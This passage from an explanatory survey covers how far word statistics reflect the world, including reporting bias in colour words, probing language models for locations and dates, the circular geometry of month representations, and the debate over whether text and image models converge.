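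Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models could learn from disappointed expectations, expressed in sentences of the form "this happened, yet that did not follow". Five models had to choose the more likely of two causes or effects of an event. When they could also use such sentences, accuracy fell for four of them. The models associated onions with watering eyes, for example, but largely ignored the word "not". So a clue can be present in text without a particular model being able to use it.

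Colour became the usual test case because people can easily say what colour things are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours. They then counted how often each colour word came before each object's name in Google's collection of digitised books. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". If 90% of bananas were yellow and the rest green, writers would have to mention the colour of a green banana about 39 times as often as that of a yellow one to produce this ratio.

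In the books, writers also mentioned colour less often for objects with one typical colour. Objects such as carrots had a colour word in front of them 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. For the objects with one typical colour, the most common colour word was the right one only 43.9% of the time. The best language model that Paik and colleagues tested, which was trained without images, scored 42.9%. They concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

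*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shapes, materials and sizes. Colours collected from photograph labels were right for 80.2% of the one-colour objects, while colours from Wikipedia were right for 35.5%. Leaving out the obvious does not explain every error in text. Wikipedia's most common colour for penguins was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models did no better than smaller ones, and suggested that the remedy lay in the data.

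But the models in these studies were small. In the same year, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the 521 objects to much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Each model had to complete a sentence like "It is known that most bananas have the color". These are the results for four sizes of GPT-3, with five worked examples in the prompt:

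| Parameters (estimated) | Right colour, one-colour objects | Correlation with people, all objects | Correlation with word counts, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 19.7% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.3% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 6.7 billion | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 175 billion | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The smallest model did worse than counting pairs of words, and the largest got nearly twice as many objects right as the counts did. As the models grew, they at first agreed more with both the people and the counts. Agreement with the counts then levelled off, while agreement with the people kept rising and eventually became higher. PaLM showed a similar pattern, and its largest version scored 80.8%. Of ten PaLM errors that Liu and colleagues analysed, only one was a clear mistake (red picnic baskets).

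This is strong evidence against the idea that a model trained on text must repeat the most common word pairs, but it doesn't show that the models learned something the text doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sequences of two or three words are only part of the distribution of text, and that the typical colour may appear in longer passages. The word "most" may matter too. People write "green banana" when a banana is unusual, but they are unlikely to write that most bananas are green. A model that matched the text perfectly could therefore make "green" the most likely colour just before "banana" and still finish "most bananas are" with "yellow".

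### Impossible and unlikely events

Newer tests measure whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones, and the results are more mixed. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to act as chatbots, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen. In one set of sentences, the cure for a disease "was discovered by the" doctor, guest, medication or stamp. The models were good at giving "doctor" a higher probability than "stamp". But when the choice was between endings like "guest" and "medication", every model gave the impossible one the higher probability at least half the time. A guest could discover a cure and a medication couldn't, but the word "medication" is more closely associated with cures and diseases.

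Larger models were no better at these comparisons. Michaelov and colleagues also tested the Pythia family of models throughout training, and none scored above chance at any point. The English test had only 154 pairs of sentences, but a Mandarin test with 57 pairs gave much the same result.

Earlier work had already shown that models found it harder to recognize unlikely events than impossible ones. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) compared sentences made of the same words in a different order, so that no model could succeed by choosing the sentence with more common words. One event was impossible in some pairs, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", and only unlikely in others, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

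| | One event impossible | One event unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| Five language models | 93–98% | 74–84% |
| Positive PMI | 66% | about chance (50%) |

The last row uses a score based on how strongly each verb goes with its subject and object. The language models clearly extracted more from text than these associations, especially for the unlikely events, where the associations were useless. Larger models narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pair but did not close it. Reporting bias may partly explain the gap. Texts almost never describe a laptop buying something, which matches reality, but people are likely to write about a boy tutoring his nanny because it is unusual.

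A model's output probabilities may also understate what it has learned. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked instead at its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a sentence. They took pairs of sentences about, for example, a probable and an impossible event, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. The result was a direction inside the network along which they could place new sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters, such directions sorted events at least as well as the output probabilities did, and sometimes far better. This was also true of pairs designed to mislead, in which the impossible sentence contained the more closely related word.

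For example, 5% of people thought it possible to clean a cloud. The estimate based on one Gemma 2 model's activations was 9%, and the estimate based on its output probabilities was 57%. Also, 5% of people thought it possible to stay awake for five years, while the estimates were 25% from activations and 60% from output probabilities.

Michaelov and colleagues showed that the models' predictions do not reliably follow what is possible, and Lepori and colleagues showed that models often contain information about what is possible anyway. Both can be right, because a word's probability depends on much besides whether the event could happen. But Lepori and colleagues, like the researchers who tested entailment, needed sentences that people had already labelled to find the directions. They showed that the models represent the distinction between possible and impossible events in some form, but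 found only preliminary evidence that the models use it when they write. The models in both studies are also well behind today's best, so the failures may not carry over to current chatbots.

### Words, guesses and chances

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the probability a model gives to a word shouldn't be treated as its estimate of how likely the event is, though many researchers treat it that way. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues stories about the coin should produce "heads" as often as writers do, which will be 60% only if they report every toss faithfully. If someone asks the model to guess the next toss, it should answer "heads" every time, because that guess is right most often. Its probability for the word should then be close to 100%, which doesn't mean it is overconfident about the coin.

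Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the chance in words or numbers. They think a model that has the right figure should then give it. Current models do not always have the right figure. Other researchers have found that the chances models state are often poorly calibrated. For example, events given a 70% chance do not happen 70% of the time. Even so, the stated chances were more accurate than those taken from word probabilities.

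This distinction limits what the evidence on reporting bias can show. A model that writes "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" may be matching its training text, and may still answer correctly when asked what colour bananas usually are. The mismatch would count against recoverability only if the model also got the colour wrong when asked directly.

The mirroring claim does not hold for text in general. Rates of mention differ by factors of thousands, and selective reporting can create dependencies that do not exist in the world. Some word statistics, such as those of place names, do track the world, but this has to be checked subject by subject. The same evidence is more favourable to the recoverability claim. For example, large models recovered most typical colours from text alone, although text was thought to hide them.

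But colours may be an easy case. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions used to train models to connect words with pictures. The word "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion, and black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse. They estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions describe where one thing is relative to another, and another 0.1% mention what is absent from the picture. People write captions like "at the game today!" without counting the 37 people standing behind the field.

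Models trained on such captions did badly at counting, spatial relations, negation, and telling what happens before or after an event. Kamath and colleagues found that more captions, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem. The formula for reporting bias predicts this, because adding captions of the same kind does not change how often things are mentioned. General text contains more counting and negation than captions do, so models trained on it need not fail at the same tasks. Asking people for the missing information did help. Annotators given more detailed instructions described where things were, and how many there were, two to three times as often for the same photographs.

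## Where word statistics follow time and place

The best evidence that text statistics mirror the world comes from time and place. The names of nearby cities, such as Memphis and Nashville, occur together in text more often than the names of distant ones, and the same is true of neighbouring months. Researchers have used such counts to draw rough maps and calendars, and a recent theory explains why this works. How often writers mention an event is a less reliable guide to how often it happens, since they are far more likely to mention a plane crash than a car crash.

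### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to draw a map of the United States from newspaper articles. They took samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s. They used latent semantic analysis, which records the paragraphs each word appears in and compresses that record to 300 numbers. Comparing these numbers gave a similarity score for every pair among 50 large cities. They then arranged 50 points on a flat sheet so that the distances between them fitted the scores as closely as possible.

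The arrangement loosely resembled the real map. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could have produced the resemblance. So Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often two city names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, and got a score of 0.32. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank square, their average guesses scored 0.56.

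Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, later improved on these figures. By changing settings such as the minimum length of an article, they got scores above 0.6 for all three newspapers. They also tried estimating the location of each of the 50 cities by averaging the true locations of the places with which the city had the highest PMI, drawn from a set of 1,283 other places. This raised the scores to between 0.78 and 0.91. This second method uses the text only to find which places are near one another, and uses the known locations to turn that into a map.

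The number of times a newspaper mentioned a city also correlated with the city's population, at 0.85 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.84 for the *New York Times* and 0.61 for the *Los Angeles Times*. Some cities were large exceptions. The *New York Times* sample mentioned Boston 1,679 times and Chicago 856 times, though Chicago had nearly five times as many people. The Memphis students' guesses about population correlated better with the newspapers' counts (0.67 to 0.69) than with the census (0.51), so the students may have absorbed the same bias. On average they guessed that Las Vegas had 1.5 million people, when the figure in the study was 258,295.

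A map could be recovered from text because writers state where cities are, or merely because they mention nearby cities together. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) used artificial text to separate these two explanations. Each corpus had 10,000 true statements about 20 imaginary cities, such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". Every pair of cities appeared equally often in half of the corpora, while nearby pairs appeared more often in the rest. They then tried to reconstruct the maps using four standard methods, including latent semantic analysis and positive PMI.

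When nearby pairs appeared more often, the methods produced a significant match in 23 of 24 tests, and some of the maps were perfect. When all pairs appeared equally often, they succeeded in only 2 of 24, although the text still included statements about which city was north of which. Avery and colleagues also tried a model that stored every sentence and compared them only when asked about a city, and it could reconstruct the maps from the evenly sampled text. So the maps were recoverable even when word frequencies didn't reflect them, but only by a method that used those statements.

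### Reading coordinates off a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Meta's Llama-2 models, which learned only from text, represent locations and dates. They ran the names of places, people and works through each model and recorded its activations at the last token of each name. Then they trained a linear probe, which predicts a coordinate or a date as a weighted sum of the activations, and tested it on names it had not seen. The results below are for the largest model, and R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for.

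| What the probe predicted | Names in dataset | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the US | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| Date of *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 |

The model also uses some of this information. In the smallest Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron whose activity tracked release dates. Setting it to different values changed the decade the model gave for a famous song, film and book. When they switched off a neuron that tracked location, the predictions that worsened most included those of towns' climate classes, which depend on location.

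But a probe can be accurate even if the model has no detailed map. If the model represented only which country each place was in, the probe could learn each country's location from its training examples and put every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving out one country at a time while training the probe. The probe did worse on the omitted country, but still much better than chance. It tended to put that country in the right direction from the others, though not in the right position.

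Barenholtz found stronger evidence for the simpler explanation. In *World Properties without World Models*, he repeated the test on the worldwide places and the historical figures using fixed word vectors, which don't change with context. The average vector of the words in each name predicted location with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. The smallest Llama-2 scored 0.87 and 0.78, but most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Predicting location from the country alone gives an R² of 0.96. Within countries, the model's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, and replacing each prediction with the average for its country improved accuracy.

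Barenholtz also looked for the words that indicate a place's location. Names of places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further south were closer to "dengue". Ordinary vocabulary can therefore carry rough geographic information. This is good evidence that text reflects where things are, but weaker evidence that the model has a map. Even a good map would not show what causes what, and Gurnee and Tegmark call their findings ingredients of a world model rather than a causal model.

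### Why the months form a circle

Language models also represent the months as points around a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this circle to a regularity in word counts. They start with a table that gives every pair of words a score:

score(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

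The score is close to PMI, calculated with natural logarithms, but it always stays between −2 and 2.

In Wikipedia, the score for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March score about the same as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. A smaller cycle makes the consequences easier to see. Here are invented scores for the four seasons:

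| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Autumn | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Winter | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

Word vectors compress the table by keeping its largest components. A component is a pattern of numbers, one for each season, that the table only multiplies by a constant. For example, multiplying the spring row by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1.3 × 1 + (−0.7) × (−1) = 2. The summer row gives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and the other two rows give −2 and 0. The result, (2, 0, −2, 0), is the original pattern doubled. The table also doubles (0, 1, 0, −1). These two patterns are a cosine and a sine that each complete one wave a year.

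A season's coordinate on a component is its number in the pattern, after scaling the pattern to length 1, times the square root of the constant. For the first pattern, the scaled numbers are 1/√2, 0, −1/√2 and 0, and multiplying by √2 turns them back into 1, 0, −1 and 0. The two patterns together give these positions:

- spring (1, 0)
- summer (0, 1)
- autumn (−1, 0)
- winter (0, −1)

The seasons lie in order on a circle of radius 1. Of the two remaining patterns, (1, 1, 1, 1) is the same for every season, so it does not distinguish them, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has a constant of only 0.4. The second pattern moves spring and autumn 0.32 above the plane of the circle and summer and winter 0.32 below it.

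Every table with this symmetry has sines and cosines as its components, whatever its numbers. But the yearly wave is the largest only if scores fall as the seasons get further apart. Suppose writers mostly contrasted summer with winter and spring with autumn, so that opposite seasons scored 0.7 and neighbouring ones −0.7. The constant for the yearly waves would drop to 0.6, and the constant for the alternating pattern would rise to 3.4. The main component would then group summer with winter and spring with autumn, and would not show the order of the seasons.

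The months behave in the required way. Their scores fall roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so the yearly wave is the largest component and faster waves are smaller. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle both in word vectors based on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When they treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves. The word "May" was out of place in the word vectors because it is also a verb. It was much closer to its predicted position in Gemma's activations, where it followed the phrase "The month of the year is", which rules out the verb.

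### Years and states

The scores for pairs of historical years also depend mainly on the gap between the years, but the years don't form a cycle. The rows of the table no longer wrap around, because 1700 isn't next to 2020. The components are still waves, but their lengths no longer fit exactly into the period. The slowest wave is low in the early years and high in the late ones, and the next slowest is high in the middle and lower at both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open curve shaped like a horseshoe.

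This explains why a linear probe can recover a date. The slowest wave separates early years from late ones, and a weighted sum that includes faster waves can place each year more precisely. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probe's squared error, and this limit roughly halves when the number of components doubles. For places, which vary in two dimensions, the number of components has to quadruple to halve the limit. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) also finds a curve of this general kind in a larger model by fitting one to Llama-2's activations for 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020.

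For places, Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous US states. The states are not evenly spaced, so there is no simple formula for the components, and the researchers calculated them numerically from a table in which the score for two states depended only on the distance between their centres. The largest components changed gradually across the country, as did those of the word vectors and of Gemma's activations.

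Some patterns in the representations come from language and history rather than distance. Gemma's largest component for the states separated names with two tokens, such as "New York" and "West Virginia", from the rest, so Karkada and colleagues excluded it. Gemma also processes years digit by digit and represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as similar. In the word vectors, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about them.

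### Removing the pairs of months

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing those pairs should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set the score for every pair of months in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts. They describe this as removing the sentences in which two months co-occur, but it changes less, because deleting sentences would also alter the counts for the other words in them. They then calculated a new vector of 1,000 numbers for each of the 25,000 words in the vocabulary.

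The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out "May" because of its other meaning.) The similarities between the new vectors even came close to the original scores that they had erased.

The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a smaller test with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months again fell into order. They did not when the seasonal words were replaced with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". This also suggests why standard methods failed on Avery and colleagues' evenly sampled corpora, which had no words for snow, harbours or local politicians to show which cities were near each other.

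The result depended on compression. Vectors with 25,000 numbers each could have reproduced the whole table, including the zeros, but vectors with 1,000 numbers could keep only its largest patterns. Thousands of words contribute to the seasonal pattern, and the researchers had changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries.

### The season as a hidden variable

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a latent variable, the time of year t. Each word has its own favourite time, and becomes more or less common as the year moves towards it or away from it:

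P(word at time t) = P(word) × [1 + g(t − the word's favourite time)]

The function g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. Suppose a word is 1.8 times as common as usual in its own season, 0.2 times as common in the opposite one, and as common as usual in the other two:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ski" and "December" | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| "April" | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
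| "July" | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

If words occur independently within each season, we can multiply two words' rows season by season and average the products to find how often the words occur together relative to chance. For "ski" and "December", this gives (3.24 + 1 + 0.04 + 1) / 4 = 1.32, so they occur together 32% more often than chance. The ratio is 1.00 for "ski" and "April" and 0.68 for "ski" and "July". Any two words whose use peaks a quarter of a year apart also have a ratio of 1.00. The symmetry therefore follows from the hidden season.

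As with the farmer's three weather records, the indicators reveal the hidden variable, but here there are thousands of indicators, so losing a few pairs hardly matters. The model is a simplification, because "ski" and "slope" occur together in every season. Karkada and colleagues show that the circle still appears in a version where words also differ in other ways, such as gender or number.

### Distances without directions

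Like PMI, each score is the same whichever word comes first. Reversing the seasons in the invented table, so that winter follows spring, would leave the scores unchanged. The scores alone therefore cannot show the order in which the seasons follow one another. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge the same limitation in their maps. Their method cannot distinguish the United States from a mirror image with New York on the Pacific. A sentence such as "March comes after February" can state the order, but a table of co-occurrences does not record what the sentence states.

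The same symmetry means that the score can't show the direction of causes. "Beach" and "hurricane" both belong to the warmer part of the year, so they should have a positive score, but closing the beaches would not stop a hurricane. In the latent variable model, the season accounts for their whole association, just as a shared ability can explain why two test results are correlated.

Word counts also match the world less closely than the mirroring claim suggests. The number of sentences that mention both January and February reflects how far apart the months are, but only after someone has converted the scores into distances. It cannot reflect how often they coincide, because the two months never happen at the same time.

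### Why time and place are easy cases

Distance is symmetric. Memphis is as far from Nashville as Nashville is from Memphis, so a symmetric count can fully capture the distance between them. Causation is not symmetric, and neither are many other relations, such as parenthood and ownership.

Nearby things also tend to be more closely related, a pattern geographers call Tobler's first law. In *Terabytes of tobler*, Hecht and Moxley tested the law on links between Wikipedia articles in 22 languages, and the review *Geo-Text Data and Data-Driven Geospatial Semantics* (2018) describes their study as confirming it. People travel, trade and argue with their neighbours, and then write about it. But text need not match the strength of these ties. According to the same review, mentions of two places together in the news fall off more slowly with distance than people's movements between them do, and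 the effect of distance varies with the topic. *Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) finds a similar slow decline on Twitter, where people use a place's name most in a core area and progressively less further away.

Reporting bias is also less of a problem here. Suppose a newspaper mentions Boston ten times as often as its size would justify, whatever else the story is about. Boston then appears ten times as often with every other city, but its own frequency is also ten times as high, and PMI divides one by the other. A bias towards particular pairs, such as "green" with "banana", does not cancel. The symmetry holds for months because writers favour hardly any particular pair of them. The world wars disturbed the curve of years because writers link those years to one another more often than we would expect from the gaps between them.

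In many subjects, words cannot be arranged by such a distance. Karkada and colleagues note that their theory does not explain how models represent hierarchies, such as the classification of animals. A dog is a kind of mammal, which is a one-way relation rather than a number of steps along a line or around a circle.

### Where the circle stops being a calendar

The days of the week also form a ring, but the space between two neighbouring days does not seem to represent the hours between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used mainly Llama-3.1-8B to test an earlier suggestion that it might. Adding a clock time to a sentence about a day moved the day's position by at most 6 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

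Gupta and colleagues also intervened on the model. When a sentence such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" was about to give an hour, pushing the activation for "Wednesday" along the ring towards the next day hardly changed the predicted hour. Pushing it in a different direction, which separated early times from late ones, shifted the prediction by one or two hours. They conclude that the ring is better understood as seven separate states, arranged in a circle in the order of the days, than as a continuous week in which Monday night leads into Tuesday morning.

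*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds more support for the circles, since distances between days and months inside a model roughly match distances between its answers. The two results may be compatible, because Gupta and colleagues saw changes in steps when they moved the activations near the start of the network, but smoother changes close to the output.

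A model can also represent months in a circle without using the circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by going halfway round the calendar. They showed this by copying part of the model's activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then often answered with the sum from the months question.

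The model answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the interval was a year or less. Most of its errors came when the count went past December, as in "two months after December", even though it represented the months in a circle. For longer intervals, it often computed the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, but then gave the wrong month.

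## Whether models of text and models of images converge

Word statistics can place months and cities near their neighbours. If text carries the structure of the world more generally, a model trained on text should come to resemble a model trained on another record of the world, such as photographs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is already happening, and that neural networks converge on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they improve, whatever data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly learn what casts them. Retests in 2026 confirm that the two kinds of model resemble each other, but more coarsely than the hypothesis predicts.

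### Counting shared neighbours

An image model and a language model turn their inputs into vectors whose numbers have nothing to do with each other, so Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They take pictures with captions, give the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, and check whether both models place the same items close together. Here is an invented example with four captioned pictures, counting only the single nearest neighbour of each:

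| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | tennis ball | lime | no |
| lime | lemon | lemon | yes |
| tennis ball | lemon | racket | no |
| racket | tennis ball | tennis ball | yes |

Two of the four match, so the score is 0.5. Random neighbours would give a score of 0.33 on average, because each item has only three possible neighbours.

Huh and colleagues tested models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The score is the average share of a picture's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Unrelated models would score about 0.01, and identical ones would score 1. The highest score was 0.16, so even the best-matched pair shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

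Huh and colleagues' main evidence is that the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. Better image models also matched language models more closely. They suggest that a model with many tasks has few workable ways to represent its data, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

### The argument from co-occurring events

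Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, such as one day's weather after another. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a sentence. A learner sees pairs of pictures, or pairs of sentences, and has to judge whether each pair comes from neighbouring times or was drawn at random. It gives each item a vector and scores a pair by the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

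If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the odds that items a and b come from neighbouring times are P(a, b) to P(a) · P(b). The learner does best when its score is the logarithm of those odds, up to a constant:

v(a) · v(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

The logarithm is the PMI of a and b, much as in word2vec. So one learner recovers the PMI between pictures and the other the PMI between sentences.

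To connect the two, Huh and colleagues assume that observation is one-to-one, meaning that each event always produces the same picture and the same sentence, and no two events share either. Observation then only relabels events, which leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the PMI between two sentences equals the PMI between the events they describe and between the pictures of those events. Both learners therefore arrive at the same similarities.

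This assumption is the mirroring claim in mathematical form. It sets the dependencies among sentences equal to those among events, so the argument can't be evidence that they are equal.

An example with weather shows what happens without it. Suppose 10% of days are stormy, 30% drizzly and 60% fine. The days on either side of a stormy day are stormy 40% of the time, drizzly 30% and fine 30%, and half of the days next to a drizzly day are also drizzly. The table gives the PMI of neighbouring days in bits, first for the weather itself and then for three kinds of text. The first kind uses "rain" for both storms and drizzle. The second never mentions fine days. In the third, writers report a stormy day next to a fine one at four times the rate of any other pair.

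| Neighbouring days | Weather | One word for both | No fine days | Calm over-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| storm and storm | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| storm and drizzle | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| storm and fine | −1.0 | −0.7 | none | 0.1 |

A camera that photographed every day and showed storms and drizzle differently would give the first column, but none of the texts does. In the last column, storms and fine days seem to be neighbours slightly more often than chance predicts, although in the actual weather they are neighbours only half as often as chance predicts.

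A reader who knew the writers' habits and the dates of the reports could undo the last two distortions, as with the selective newspapers. But nobody could tell storms from drizzle using only text that calls both "rain".

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observation is not one-to-one. A description can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that models may converge only to the extent that text and images share information.

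Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further problems. PMI may differ between datasets of the same kind, let alone between text and pictures. A vector of a few thousand numbers may be too short to reproduce the PMI among billions of items. It is also unclear why the result should apply to language models, which don't learn by sorting pairs. Bangachev and colleagues think models share information about which attributes each thing has. They also found that text models agree less about rarer words, in the pattern expected from ordinary sampling error, so more data should improve agreement on those words.

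*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models align but rejects the Platonic reading, partly because a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to one. This seems to be mostly a dispute about wording, since Huh and colleagues do name a representation that models could converge to, the table of PMI scores. A more serious limitation is that PMI is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two events causes the other, whether it is computed from images or from text. Two models could represent the association between low barometer readings and storms in exactly the same way without either representing what would happen if someone pushed the needle.

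### A theorem about paired views

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) gives a different proof. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns from pairs of inputs that its designers treat as views of each other. Training pulls the vectors for the two inputs together while keeping the vectors as a whole spread out. If an image JEPA and a text JEPA learn from pairs that connect the same states of the world, and the training problem has only one best solution apart from rotations, then both networks learn the same arrangement of vectors, apart from a rotation. Another theorem limits how far apart the arrangements can be when the pairs differ between the two media.

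This proof also assumes that each picture or caption fully determines the state of the world. Within weeks, Li (2026) replied in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that captions leave things out, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments it is supposed to explain. Balestriero and LeCun had themselves noted that a caption describes only part of a photograph.

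Li also found a difficulty in the ideal case, where every pair consists of two views of one state. Training then requires two captions of a beach to get the same vector, but it doesn't determine whether the beach should be nearer to a harbour or to a bus. Two networks can therefore both reach the lowest possible loss with unrelated arrangements of vectors. The theorem requires pairs that also connect different states and determine a single arrangement.

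A language model learns to connect the start of a document with its continuation, and these two parts share an author and a style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun instead trained text networks on different descriptions of the same image. One with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on the test with 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger, scored 0.154. Next-token prediction on the same texts needed 42 times as many samples as training on paired descriptions to reach the same score.

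But the texts included two descriptions of each image, both written by a program that had processed the image, and the pairing showed which descriptions belonged together. The result is therefore good evidence that descriptions can carry a lot of visual structure, but much weaker evidence about what a model can learn from ordinary books and web pages.

### Chance, crowding and captions

Alignment scores can rise as models grow even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Some measures also rise with the number of dimensions in the vectors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the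 captions among the pictures and counting only the part of the score above what the shuffled captions produced.

After this correction, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of vectors. For one of these measures, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for a measure of shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. However, models in which the same items were neighbours differed in how far apart those items were.

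*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The study joined all the items in each model into a single tree, using the links with the shortest total length. The better the models were, the more links their trees shared, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the original argument implies that distances should agree. The evidence therefore supports the weaker conclusion that models increasingly agree on which items are related.

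The size of the collection matters even more. If we add a frying pan to the invented example, the picture nearest to the racket is now the pan, while the nearest caption is still the tennis ball, so a match disappears even though neither model has changed.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same medium kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When the pool contains many cars, an image model may match a car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

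When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection, to 1% of it, the score stayed stable. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it had measured only broad agreement. Longer captions increased agreement, but on pictures from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the improvement stopped once descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement between text and image models was only 51–58% of the agreement between two image models, by a measure that compares the full ranking of distances.

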